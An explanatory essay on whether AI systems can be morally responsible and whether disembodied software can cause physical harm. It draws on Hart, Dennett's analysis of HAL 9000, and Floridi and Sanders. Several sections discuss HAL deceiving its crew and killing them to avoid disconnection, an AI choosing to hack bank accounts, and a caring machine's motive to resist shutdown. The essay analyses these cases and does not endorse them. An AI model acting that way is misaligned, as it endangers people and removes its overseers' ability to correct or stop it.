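# Whether artificial agents can be morally responsible, and whether systems without bodies can cause physical harm

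## What it means to be responsible, and what it means to have no body

A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it would be fitting to praise or blame them for it. Philosophers have mostly applied this idea to human beings, with some debate about children, animals and corporations. Since at least the 1980s, some philosophers and lawyers have asked whether a computer program could be morally responsible too. The question of whether a program can cause physical harm tends to come up at the same time, because many of these programs have no body, and it can sound odd to say that something without a body killed or injured a person.

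Suppose a hospital uses a program to manage the oxygen supply to its wards. One night the program sends a command that closes a motorised valve, and a patient who depends on the oxygen dies before the staff notice. No one on the staff ordered the valve closed, and the program has no hands and had no physical contact with the patient.

Whether the program was responsible for the death depends on the kind of responsibility meant. Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it is one of the causes, as a storm is of a flood, and this implies no blame. An agent is morally responsible if it is a fitting target of praise or blame for the outcome. A party is legally liable if the law requires it to pay for a harm or be punished for it, whether or not it is morally at fault. In the hospital case, different parties may well be responsible in these different senses. The program's command is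 among the causes of the death, the hospital may have to compensate the family, and the blame may belong to an engineer who skipped a test, or to nobody.

### Hart's senses of responsibility

Most writers on AI who distinguish between senses of responsibility take the distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who told the story of a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with all aboard. Karin Boxer identifies each sense in the story in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role-responsibility, which covers the duties that come with a post. He was also causally responsible for the loss of the ship. The captain maintained that the winter storms were responsible, using the word in the same causal sense. The doctors thought him responsible for his actions,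 meaning that he was sane, and Hart called this capacity-responsibility. The courts found him legally responsible for the deaths, and he is also morally responsible for them. Hart classed both as liability-responsibility.

Boxer also reports Hart's observation that saying a living person *was* responsible for some deaths identifies her as their cause, while saying she *is* responsible for them asserts that she is liable. People readily say that the oxygen program *was* responsible in the causal sense, but they argue about whether it *is* responsible in the sense of being liable.

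In Hart's scheme, storms, objects, animals and omissions can all be causes, so a machine can be causally responsible too. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, apply the scheme to AI systems and conclude that such a system can be a cause and can have tasks, such as keeping the oxygen pressure within a range. They argue that it cannot have duties, because no legal system treats it as a person and because it is not a moral agent, that is, something whose conduct can be judged right or wrong as its own. They say it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. They leave out capacity-responsibility because they assume that the people in their cases have it, which suits their purpose of mapping how responsibility divides among people and institutions. For the oxygen program, however, capacity is the sense that matters most, and it is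 an open question whether a program could ever pass the kind of examination that the doctors gave the captain.

Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts of responsibility, but Hart's four are enough for the hospital, where the most common mistake is taking "cause" to mean "culprit". In an earlier version of their paper, Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advised people investigating patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame and liability. They rightly object that investigators who cannot talk about causes cannot find out how a patient came to harm.

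Legal liability can also be divided into civil and criminal. A court can order compensation without considering anyone's state of mind, so civil liability for a computer is conceivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* describe a 1985 proposal in which Snapper suggested insurance, modelled on malpractice cover, to fund reparations for harm by computers. He left out criminal responsibility. Serious crimes usually require mens rea, a guilty state of mind. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, observed that the mental conditions for punishment are easiest to state as excuses, such as being unconscious at the time or mistaken about the physical consequences of one's movements. A prosecutor of the oxygen program would first have to explain what it would mean for a program to be conscious or mistaken.

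### The conditions of moral responsibility

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, lists the four usual conditions for moral responsibility: a capacity for agency, some causal contribution to the outcome, control and knowledge. Someone who lacks the capacity, or who played no part in what happened, is exempt, so the question of blame does not arise. Someone who has the capacity but lacked control or knowledge at the time has an excuse, though others may still reject it if the ignorance was negligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives a standard example of the excuse from ignorance, in which a person flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that she is to blame for it.

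The oxygen program meets the causal condition, which is easy to meet. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. In the hospital, the set might contain the closed valve, a patient who could not manage without oxygen, an empty reserve cylinder and an alarm that nobody heard. Without the closing of the valve, the other conditions would not have been sufficient for the death, so the closing counts as a cause, and so does the command that produced it. The empty cylinder and the unheard alarm also pass the test, so meeting the causal condition settles little about blame.

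Whether the program controls the valve depends partly on how control is defined. Porter quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition, on which A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of its normal states A wants B to be in. The program can open or shut the valve, but whether it *wants* to do either is disputed. Porter also draws on a more demanding account from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which requires that the act come from the agent's own deliberation and that this deliberation respond to reasons, including moral ones. A controller that shuts a valve whenever a pressure reading crosses a threshold does not meet this requirement. The answer is less clear for a system that weighs competing demands on the supply and produces a statement of its reasons.

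Much the same split appears over knowledge. A capable program might have the flow rate for every bed and the patient's medical record, and might accurately forecast that this patient will die within minutes of losing oxygen. The program has knowledge if that means accurate information that guides behaviour, but many philosophers would deny that it has any if knowledge requires understanding what death is.

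The capacity for agency is the most disputed condition. In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Lacey (2015) describes Hart's version as the abilities to understand the considerations that bear on an action and to direct one's own behaviour. Porter asks for more, and she distinguishes moral agents from morally responsible agents. A moral agent, in her thin sense, can respond to reasons that concern the good of others, and she thinks that children and some animals qualify. A morally responsible agent must also be able to control and understand her own actions, foresee some of their consequences, and recognise herself as someone whom others may resent or thank. One can therefore accept that a machine is a moral agent but deny that it is responsible for anything, as several philosophers do.

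Not everyone accepts the list. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, adds the ability to be affected by other people's reactions, arguing that it is pointless to blame something that cannot feel the blame. It also argues that an agent can be responsible for events it could not control once they had begun. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. He did control that choice, however, so the example may show only that the relevant control can come earlier than the harm. The point matters for a hospital that chooses to install a program it cannot control from minute to minute.

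Some writers do not always require the causal condition. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, and *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) allows for moral responsibility based on social norms and expectations alone. These exceptions apply mainly to the people around a machine. The oxygen program did contribute to the death, but it has trouble meeting the other conditions.

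### Three things called disembodied

In religion and the philosophy of mind, a disembodied thing is usually an immaterial soul, with no mass or location. Philosophers have long puzzled over how such a thing could move matter. The puzzle doesn't arise for software, because it always runs on hardware, and each command it issues is a physical event in a circuit.

People also apply the word to software without limbs. The 2025 handbook chapter mentions a program that detects lung cancer in radiographic images and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform whose software assigns tasks to workers and handles their pay. Such programs affect bodies only through what people or other machines do with their output.

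The oxygen program differs because it has effectors, devices through which a system changes the physical world, throughout a building. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a famous fictional example of such a system. Porter and colleagues use the example of a crewless ship that collides with a crewed one. Someone could reasonably say that the ship is the system's body, but it matters little whether we call it one. Limbless software can also gain an effector easily. Connecting the cancer detector to a machine that delivers radiation would give it one, with hardly any change to its code.

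A disembodied system here means software without a self-contained body such as a robot's. It always runs on physical hardware, and it may also read sensors and control effectors installed around a building or a ship.

### Why the two questions are independent

Whether a program can cause an injury and whether it can be to blame for one are separate questions. Two cases in the 2025 chapter show how someone can cause harm without being to blame for it. In the first, a scientist is carrying a glass tube of toxin when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is a cause of their deaths, but nobody would condemn her for them. In the second, the same scientist belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose. The tube breaks and her colleagues die as before, but this time she is to blame.

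Distance does not remove blame either. As the chapter points out, a person who orders a killing is morally responsible for it without having carried it out. The chapter also describes a soldier far from the war zone who tells a drone to fire and kills the wrong man, because a manufacturing defect led the drone to supply false information. It holds this soldier less responsible than one who used a pistol because of the source of the information, not the distance. If the oxygen program escapes blame, then, it will be for some reason other than its lack of a body.

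People seem to judge cause and blame somewhat separately. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories in which an AI system hacked bank accounts, and asked them to rate the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on causation and blame. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI scored 62.2 for causation and 47.4 for blame, against 82 and 86.7 for the user. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI scored 79.5 for causation and 73.7 for blame, and the user scored about 50 on both. The participants evidently accepted software as a cause, although the harm in these stories was financial rather than physical, and they were willing to blame it when it had chosen the means. These results are evidence of how people assign blame and do not settle whether a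 machine can deserve it.

### The main positions

Dennett holds that a machine could be guilty of murder if it had higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, including its own. Other philosophers argue that a machine needs no inner life to be a moral agent, though most of them don't go as far as calling it morally responsible. The standard view, Porter and colleagues report, is that machines can be neither moral agents nor morally responsible, because they lack sentience, consciousness, understanding or reasons of their own. According to Porter's thesis, this is true of today's systems but could change. Some writers instead see responsibility as a status that a community confers, so for them the only question is whether conferring it on machines would do any good.

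Those who think the machine is not responsible for a harm disagree about whether anyone else is. Some argue that there is a responsibility gap, meaning that someone ought to be responsible but no one meets the conditions. Others hold that the people who built the system or chose to use it are responsible.

Some philosophers hold that a cause must pass something physical, such as energy, to its effect. Others require only that the effect would not have happened without the cause. If a patient dies after their oxygen valve is closed, the two groups may disagree about whether closing it caused the death, because a closed valve passes nothing to the patient.

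## Dennett's view that a machine could be guilty of murder

Dennett (1997) asked in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* whether HAL 9000, the computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had committed murder. He wrote the essay for *HAL's Legacy*, a book about the film's influence on the design of intelligent machines. The publisher reprinted the essay online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020).

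In the story, HAL controls the spaceship Discovery 1 and knows things about the mission that it must hide from the two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole. HAL makes a mistake, and the astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it. HAL learns of the plan, kills Poole outside the ship, and then cuts off the life support of three crew members in hibernation. These three deaths raise a separate problem about causation. Bowman survives and disconnects HAL by pulling out its memory units, while HAL tells him that it is afraid.

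### The Kawasaki death and the guilty mind

The essay opens with the death of a repairman at the Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, in 1981. A malfunctioning robotic arm pushed him against a gearwheel-milling machine, which crushed him. He had not followed the instructions for shutting down the arm before he entered its workspace. Dennett kept a cutting about the accident from the *Philadelphia Inquirer* and wondered why a newspaper in Philadelphia had reported it, since machines kill workers somewhere in the world every day. He thought this was because people imagine a robot as a machine that might have a mind. A thing with a mind might be capable of murder, whereas an ordinary machine can only be involved in a homicide, the killing of a person.

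Dennett called this the first robot homicide, according to his files, but an earlier one happened in 1979. Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, died when the arm of a one-ton robot hit him in the head as he was fetching a part from a storage bin. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million. The jury could decide this without any view about the robot's mind. Neither robot was a serious candidate for blame, although both caused a death.

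Murder requires mens rea, which Dennett defines using a dictionary of philosophy. The definition recognises purpose, belief and the nonmental state of negligence. It does not require the killer to feel guilt, remorse or anything else, and courts do not treat cold-blooded murderers more leniently because they lack feeling. Dennett's example is Spock, the *Star Trek* character famous for having no emotions. Spock has purposes and beliefs, so he could be guilty of murder. Dennett adds that many computer programs already have purposes and beliefs of this emotionless kind.

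The Spock example refutes the objection that a machine cannot be guilty because it would feel no remorse. It is a weaker reply to someone who thinks a machine has no experience at all, because Spock presumably sees, hears and thinks consciously even if he never feels angry. Dennett does not have to answer that second objection in HAL's case, because he accepts for the sake of discussion that HAL is conscious, as Clarke's novel describes it.

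### What Deep Blue had and what it lacked

Dennett's evidence that programs can have purposes is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue took the time to capture a pawn far from the attack. The capture was safe, but neither the machine's designers nor the grandmasters watching would have dared to make it. Dennett concludes that Deep Blue, not its designers, beat Kasparov, because none of the designers found the winning moves. Likewise, nobody credits Kasparov's teachers with his eventual victory in the match.

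The comparison with Kasparov's teachers is a reply to the common argument that whatever a program does is really the work of its programmers. Training a player and playing the game are different achievements, and different parties can get the credit for them. However, this kind of credit is much less than moral responsibility. People credit a racehorse with winning a race but do not think it could commit a crime. Dennett agrees that being the responsible opponent in a chess game is not enough for full moral responsibility.

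Dennett calls Deep Blue an intentional system, which means that people can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), he stresses that very little is needed to qualify. Someone who predicts that a potted ivy will grow around a corner because it "wants" the light has treated the ivy as an intentional system, and the prediction works, within narrow limits. A chess computer counts because the same strategy works on it, whatever is going on inside. Being an intentional system is necessary for being a person but far from sufficient. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, explains that whatever follows just from being an intentional system is true of persons, but persons may have features that some intentional systems lack.

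Deep Blue's first shortcoming is that it has no opportunity to do wrong when it plays chess, and cannot even consider cheating. A human grandmaster might deliberately lose a game to save a life or keep a promise, and we might blame one who refused to. Deep Blue would have to perceive the world beyond the board and manage many projects at once to face a choice like that. Dennett thinks it would need fixed routines beneath its chess program to coordinate its perception and movement, and layers above the program to detect inefficient habits and dead ends in its own thinking. With those upper layers, it could have beliefs about its own beliefs, and so higher-order intentionality.

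Deep Blue monitors itself a little, since it avoids searching the same branch of possible moves twice. Dennett does not count this self-monitoring, because the designers built the policy in and the machine has no flexible control over it. Deep Blue cannot discuss the themes of its own play, or notice and revise the settings it uses to evaluate positions. Dennett was less sure of these details than the published essay suggests. In a rough draft, *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996), he told the book's editor that he had found no good source on Deep Blue's structure and asked for corrections.

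### Why responsibility would need higher-order intentionality

The 1997 essay states that higher-order intentionality is necessary for moral responsibility but gives little argument for this. The draft refers readers to the 1976 paper, where Dennett lists six conditions for being a person: being rational, having beliefs and desires, being regarded by others with a certain attitude, being able to return that attitude, communicating verbally, and having a special kind of consciousness. He argues that the later conditions depend on the earlier ones.

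An agent has higher-order intentionality if it can treat others as having beliefs and desires, as we treat it. A dog that begs for supper wants food and believes that begging will produce it. It need not have any belief about what its master thinks, any more than someone who puts a coin in a vending machine believes that the machine now knows what they want. Deception is better evidence of higher-order intentionality. If an animal succeeds by getting another to act on a false belief, we can hardly explain its success without attributing to it a desire about what the other believes. But Dennett admits that a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure a predator from its nest passes this test, even though the behaviour is instinctive. Nobody holds the bird responsible for lying, so higher-order intentionality in this minimal sense cannot be what makes an agent responsible.

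The next step is communication. Dennett relies on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that to mean something by an utterance is to intend one's audience to respond in a certain way because they recognise that intention. If a man leaves the china that his daughter broke where his wife will see it, she learns what happened, but he has not told her, because she need not realise that he meant her to find it. Similarly, Dennett thought that typing instructions in Fortran, a programming language, was only a poor imitation of communicating with a computer, because the computer ran the program without having to recognise what the programmer intended.

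Communication matters for responsibility because it lets people exchange reasons. Drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe's work on intention, Dennett argues that a person is responsible for an action only if she was aware of it under the relevant description. The woman in the earlier example was aware of flipping a switch but not of causing an explosion, so she can explain why she flipped the switch but has no reasons to give for the explosion. Dennett thinks this matters because only those who can give reasons can be argued into or out of a course of action, and someone who cannot listen to reason in some matter is not responsible in that matter.

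The last step concerns reasoning with oneself. Harry Frankfurt had argued that persons differ from other animals in wanting some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act. He called a creature with desires but no such preferences among them a "wanton". Dennett explains the difference as a kind of self-persuasion. A person who wants to become less greedy has to ask herself what her motives are and then argue with, bribe or threaten herself, much as she would somebody else.

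This is a good argument for requiring more than skill. Blame is partly a demand that someone reconsider what they did, which is pointless if they cannot reconsider. The argument also explains why it matters that Deep Blue could not examine and change its own way of playing. It is more open to dispute on consciousness. Dennett says that people can have most of these complicated intentions without consciously thinking them, just as they communicated for ages before Grice described how. He makes an exception for self-persuasion, which he thinks requires episodes of conscious thought. He describes that thought by its function, as a dialogue in which one asks oneself for reasons. Someone who thinks that consciousness is something beyond what a system can do will deny that holding such a dialogue would make a machine conscious.

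Dennett also denies that meeting all six conditions is enough to make something a person. He sees personhood as an ideal that human beings only approximate, so any threshold for it would be arbitrary. A machine could therefore have higher-order intentionality and still not be morally responsible, and no test could settle whether it was.

### The evidence in HAL's lines

Dennett reads several of HAL's lines as signs that it has beliefs and desires about its own mind. When HAL cannot find a fault that it reported, it calls the matter puzzling and says it has never seen anything quite like it. An animal or a simple program can respond to something new in a new way, but HAL notices *that* it is new, which requires a memory organised so that HAL can survey its own past experience. HAL also admits that it cannot rid itself of a suspicion about the mission and finds certain stories hard to put out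 of its mind. Dennett treats this as a drawback of self-monitoring, since a system that keeps track of its thoughts has more thoughts to keep track of.

Dennett's most interesting example is HAL's assurance to Bowman that it still has "the greatest enthusiasm and confidence in the mission." HAL says this after killing four people, while Bowman is on his way to disconnect it. The line might be sincere, a desperate ploy, or even self-deception. Dennett thinks only something capable of insincerity can mean what it says. He quotes Nietzsche's remark that man first became "an interesting animal" when the human soul acquired depth and became evil, and says HAL is an interesting animal too.

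HAL's lines, however, are weaker evidence now than they were in 1997. A present-day chatbot can easily produce sentences about being puzzled or having a nagging suspicion, because its training text contains many such sentences by people who felt that way. *Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) tested whether people could tell a language model's answers from Dennett's own. On Dennett's principles, a system's actions are better evidence. HAL's conduct, like that of the deceptive animals in the 1976 paper, is hard to explain unless HAL has a view about what the astronauts believe and intend.

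Dennett came to worry about how easily such sentences persuade people. In a 2023 *Atlantic* essay, which Schliesser quotes, he warned against "counterfeit people", programs that pass for human beings online, and said that even experts find it almost impossible not to treat a thing that talks sensibly as a person. One reader quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* thought that he had little ground for this complaint. If something is an intentional system whenever it is useful to treat it as one, people who find it useful to treat chatbots as real seem to be doing what he recommended. Dennett can answer from the 1976 paper. It may well be useful to attribute beliefs to a chatbot, but that only makes it an intentional system, as ivy is. Whether it is a person depends on the more demanding conditions about reasons and self-persuasion.

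### The excuses that Dennett tests on HAL

Supposing that HAL is the kind of thing that could be guilty, it might still have an excuse. Dennett considers insanity, brainwashing and duress.

Insanity matters because HAL may have something like emotions that can go wrong. In the film, Dave tells an interviewer that HAL acts as if it has genuine emotions, that it was programmed that way to make it easier to talk to, and that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real. Dennett points out that "programmed that way" could mean that the programmers gave HAL a stock of emotional phrases to insert at suitable moments, or that they gave it internal states that redirect its attention and change its priorities, as hormones do in people. He thinks there would be good reason to build such states, because the neurologist Antonio Damasio had found that patients whose brain damage left them unnaturally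 calm made poor practical decisions. Deep Blue didn't need such states because chess is so limited.

If HAL has states of this kind, a blown fuse or the strain of the mission might disorder them. Dennett says that evidence of such a disorder would justify a verdict of diminished responsibility. The robotic arm at Akashi also malfunctioned, but it would have been exempt from responsibility even if it had worked properly.

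Whether HAL could be excused as brainwashed depends on how it acquired its aims. Dennett compares HAL's case with those of cult members and the soldier in *The Manchurian Candidate*, whose captors turn him into an assassin without his knowledge. Clarke says that HAL was *trained* for its mission, and training makes most human students more responsible. Dennett proposes that training becomes brainwashing when the agent can no longer think for itself, by which he means being "moved by reasons". An agent that thinks for itself will change its mind when someone gives it new evidence or a good argument. An agent that is more or less closed to these has a diminished capacity and is therefore less responsible for what it does.

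This test is useful for real systems because it does not depend on where their aims came from, and everyone's first aims come from outside. Dennett finds only one sign of such a disability in HAL, which is that it made a mistake even though its makers claimed the 9000 series was incapable of error. He regards that claim as the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL is a heuristic program, which takes shortcuts because it cannot search every possibility, and any such program must sometimes make mistakes. Alan Turing said in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. HAL's mistake is therefore poor evidence that it was closed to reason.

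Duress, unlike insanity and brainwashing, excuses agents who are thinking clearly. A person who kills in self-defence has an overwhelmingly good reason. If Dennett had to defend HAL in court, he would argue that disconnecting HAL was assault rather than murder, since it made HAL unconscious indefinitely and against its will. The memory boxes "were not smashed", he notes, but only moved to where HAL could not get them back. This seems to weaken the defence, because HAL then killed to avoid something that others could have reversed. Dennett replies that HAL may not have understood this. In Clarke's novel, HAL thinks of disconnection as an "unimaginable state of unconsciousness", and its trainers might be to blame for its ignorance because they never told it that it could be switched back on.

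The defence of HAL has two further problems. First, Dennett supports it by observing that someone who lets another person die out of fear for his own life is not a murderer, but HAL killed Poole rather than merely letting him die. Second, the hibernating crew members had not threatened HAL and could not have, so ordinary self-defence cannot cover their deaths. The last argument Dennett gives HAL's counsel might cover them. If HAL believed that its disconnection would endanger the whole mission, it faced the dilemma of a person who believes her life's work matters more than anything else. But we would not usually acquit a person who killed three sleeping colleagues for that reason, although we might understand why she did it.

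Dennett concludes that the ordinary questions of a murder trial would make sense in HAL's case, including whether HAL was insane, whether it was open to argument and what it believed about the threat. The answers would bear on its guilt as they would for a human defendant. Dennett does not say whether HAL is guilty. He ends by asking what he would do in HAL's place, then quotes a passage from Clarke in which HAL resolves to protect itself and continue the mission alone. He does not claim that any machine that existed in 1997 could have stood trial. Stork, in his introduction to the 2020 reprint, expected that for quite some time the relevant guilty mind would belong to a human villain using AI.

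### HAL's missing childhood

HAL has cameras, microphones and effectors throughout the ship but has never had a humanoid body. Dennett asks whether anything could become like HAL without one, and he sets out seven possible histories for such a machine, starting with the most human.

The first HAL is a man hiding behind a façade and pulling levers, like the Wizard of Oz. The second is a human brain in a vat, connected to artificial senses. The third is part brain and part computer, like the policeman in *Robocop*. The fourth is a software copy of a real person's mind. The fifth is a robot that grows up among people and later gives up its body. Dennett had in mind Cog, a humanoid robot that a team at MIT was building to learn by handling objects and making friends. The sixth never had a body but falsely remembers having one, much as the artificial people in *Blade Runner* falsely remember childhoods.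 The seventh is Clarke's own HAL, which has never had a body and knows it. Its knowledge comes from its programmers and a few weeks of electronic childhood.

Dennett rules out both ends of the list as impractical. At one end, no man behind a façade could work fast enough to keep up HAL's side of a conversation while running a ship. At the other, programmers would need hundreds of person-centuries to write HAL's knowledge of the world by hand. He concludes that the only practical way is some version of nature's, in which the system learns for years with a body, and he bets on Cog as the most likely starting point for a future HAL.

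Dennett insists that the need for a childhood is practical, not metaphysical. Once one robot had lived through the necessary childhood, a manufacturer could make thousands of copies that had never had one. The finished mind would be a very long string of digits, and in principle someone could write the same string without any robot having lived through anything. Dennett holds that the resulting machine would have the same moral standing as one with a real past, because it would have the same abilities and weaknesses. A past matters because it supplies knowledge of the world, including a "modicum" of understanding of the human condition. He asks for only a modicum because we hold responsible many people who are bad at imagining themselves in someone else's position.

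Language models have acquired a great deal of information about human life, including what hurts people and what people resent, by learning to produce text from very large collections of human writing. This is neither of the routes that Dennett thought worth considering, which were writing out the knowledge by hand and having the machine acquire it by playing with toys. His bet on embodied learning has therefore been a poor forecast of how engineers would get world knowledge into a machine, though his claim that a body is not required in principle has held up rather better.

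One can partly defend the forecast by saying that the embodied childhoods did take place, but that they belonged to the people who wrote the text. Dennett (2019) later said something close to this in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, describing AI systems as "parasitic on human intelligence" because they extract patterns from whatever human beings have produced. But if a childhood supplies only knowledge, it should not matter that a machine gets that knowledge second-hand, because the mass-produced copies of HAL would too.

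It is harder to say whether a childhood supplies something besides knowledge. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) grants that AI systems may be able to represent complex moral judgments, but denies that this gives them the control over their judgments that responsibility requires. According to *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk on Dennett's late views, he changed his mind in 2017 and suggested that a real mind must consist of parts that have simple forms of caring and agency of their own, as living cells might. The speaker argues that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, does not really care whether it wins, and that language models may likewise have rich models of the world but nothing at stake in it.

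If that is right, text can give a system the modicum of understanding that Dennett required in 1997 without giving it real purposes, which were also part of his account of mens rea. A biological body is still not necessary on the abstract's account, since other materials could be organised in the same way. But its claim about caring parts is still a proposal, based more on intuitions about which systems care than on measurement. The wider dispute is also unresolved. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides the literature into those who think a sufficiently complex AI system could in principle be a moral agent and those who think current systems lack consciousness, understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

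### Tools, promises and Superman

By 2019 Dennett was arguing that nobody should build a machine like HAL. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* he says we are making tools, not colleagues, and that the great danger is failing to appreciate the difference. He still holds that a machine could in principle be as autonomous as any person. But in his view the systems of the time were not yet agents, because they could not reflect on their own goals or be moved by reasons. This part of his case depends more on the state of the technology than the rest does. Current language models often revise an answer when a user points out an error, which at least resembles being moved by reasons.

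The rest of Dennett's case starts from a challenge he set his students at Tufts University. He asked them to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, not for a human owner. The robot would have to deserve the legal status of a morally responsible agent, which small children lack. Understanding the clauses and being able to hold a pen would not be enough.

Dennett objects that such a robot, like Superman, would be too invulnerable to make a credible promise. If it broke the contract, we would have no effective way to penalise it. Prison would hardly inconvenience it unless its designers had installed a craving to wander, and a clever robot might find a way to disable the craving. Dismantling it would not kill it if someone had kept the information in its design and software. Dennett asks how human morality would change if we could back ourselves up every week.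 Someone could dive off a high bridge on Saturday for the thrill, and on Sunday a copy restored from Friday night's backup would wake up with no memory of the dive. He concludes that we should make something like oracles, with no conscience and no fear of death, and should license the people who operate them.

This is consistent with the 1997 essay on HAL, in which Dennett called higher-order intentionality a necessary condition of responsibility and left room for others. The 2019 essay adds the condition that the agent must have something to lose. Both essays also assume that a computer survives as long as its information does, which is why disconnection counts as assault and not murder in the trial of HAL, and why dismantling a robot is not much of a threat in the argument about promises.

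In 1997 Dennett was willing to consider whether HAL was guilty, although a manufacturer could have copied HAL by the thousand, and he did not ask how a court could punish it. This is still in some tension with the view that an agent with nothing to lose cannot be responsible, which would rule out HAL's guilt from the start.

But invulnerability probably does not disqualify an agent from being guilty. A promise is credible if there is reason to expect that the promisor will keep it, while guilt depends on what someone has already done and why. If Superman broke a solemn promise for his own amusement, people would rightly blame him, even though no prison could hold him. Promises can also be credible without fear of punishment, because people trust those who have a reputation to protect or who care about keeping their word. HAL cares about its mission, so taking it off the mission would be a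 penalty even if its memory were safe. Dennett has therefore shown at most that a machine with backups would be a bad party to a contract if it had nothing else at stake. Robert Sparrow's related worry about whether anyone can punish a machine also needs a further argument to get from punishment to guilt.

### An agent that can really be lost

Dennett's argument is narrower than the comparison with Superman suggests. He says that artificial agents would not share our mortality "without special provision", and that his point about copying applies to robots "of the usually imagined sorts", with digital software and memories. This leaves open what he should say about a machine that someone could permanently destroy.

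Suppose the hospital's oxygen program is far more capable than before and has spent ten years learning how the wards work. Everything it has learned is on one machine, in a form no one can copy. It promises the nurses that it will never close the valve of an occupied bed without their confirmation, and the hospital says it will erase the machine if the program breaks the promise.

The hospital's threat is now real, but it makes the promise more credible only if it affects the program's behaviour. A program that is indifferent to erasure may be irreplaceable, as a unique painting is, and still have nothing to lose. If it has goals it can pursue only while running, erasure would frustrate them, so it has a reason to keep its word. The nurses would also need some assurance that no one had secretly found a way to copy it. If these conditions are met, Dennett's objection no longer applies, and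 he would have to judge the program's responsibility by the criteria he used for Deep Blue and HAL, such as whether it can examine its own aims and respond to reasons.

Partial loss is harder to judge. Many copies of a language model can run at once, and each might keep its own record of its work. If the hospital deletes the only record of what one copy did on the wards, the general design survives, but that copy's experience is lost. Dennett's test is whether someone has preserved the information in the "design and software", and it is unclear whether an agent has died by that test. Blame is hard to assign for the same reason. If one of a thousand identical HALs commits a murder, the others share the character that led to the crime but have not killed anyone.

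Giving a machine something to lose could also make it more dangerous. *Desire homuncularism* points out that a system that really cares about its goals is more likely to fight for them than an indifferent one, which should be easier to shut down safely. HAL, for example, killed because it expected to lose consciousness and leave its mission unfinished. The fear that would make a machine's promises credible on Dennett's account would also give it a motive to kill anyone who tried to switch it off. This supports his preference for tools as a matter of policy, but it leaves open whether a machine that killed from that motive would be guilty.

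## Views on which a machine needs no inner life to be a moral agent

Dennett held that a machine could be guilty only if it had beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. Several other philosophers require less, or something different. They agree that a machine could be a moral agent without feeling anything, but they disagree about what it would need. Most of them do not say that any existing machine deserves blame.

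### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, want to judge the conduct of machines without first settling whether machines have minds. In their example, a collector discussing a used car may notice how many owners it has had, a mechanic that the engine is not original, and an economist that spare parts are expensive. Floridi and Sanders call each set of observable features a level of abstraction, and they think the question "Is this an agent?" has no answer until someone chooses a level.

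At the chosen level, a system is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other, so that a stimulus changes its state. It is autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus. It is adaptable if its experience can change its rules for moving from one state to another, which an observer would describe as learning.

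Their main example is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position in the game, and the coloured beads in a box stand for the moves available there. The operator picks Menace's move by taking a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads for the moves it made. If the game is a draw, he doubles them, and if Menace wins, he quadruples them. After enough games, the losing moves have disappeared from the boxes and Menace never loses.

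Someone who watches a single game sees a machine that responds to its opponent but does not learn. Someone who watches a long tournament sees it improve, so at that level Menace meets all three criteria and is an agent. But someone who can look inside the boxes sees that the rule for choosing a move never changes, only the number of beads. At that level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

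For Floridi and Sanders, a moral agent is any agent that can do moral good or evil. They imagine watching a hospital through a security camera and seeing two figures, H and W, who record their patients' condition, make flexible decisions and change their methods after a failure. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is a human and the other is a machine, but the viewer can't tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that anyone who accepts one of them as a moral agent must accept the other. By this standard, the hospital's oxygen program is a moral agent if it learns from previous nights, but a controller that always shuts a valve at the same pressure is not, even though it could kill the same patient.

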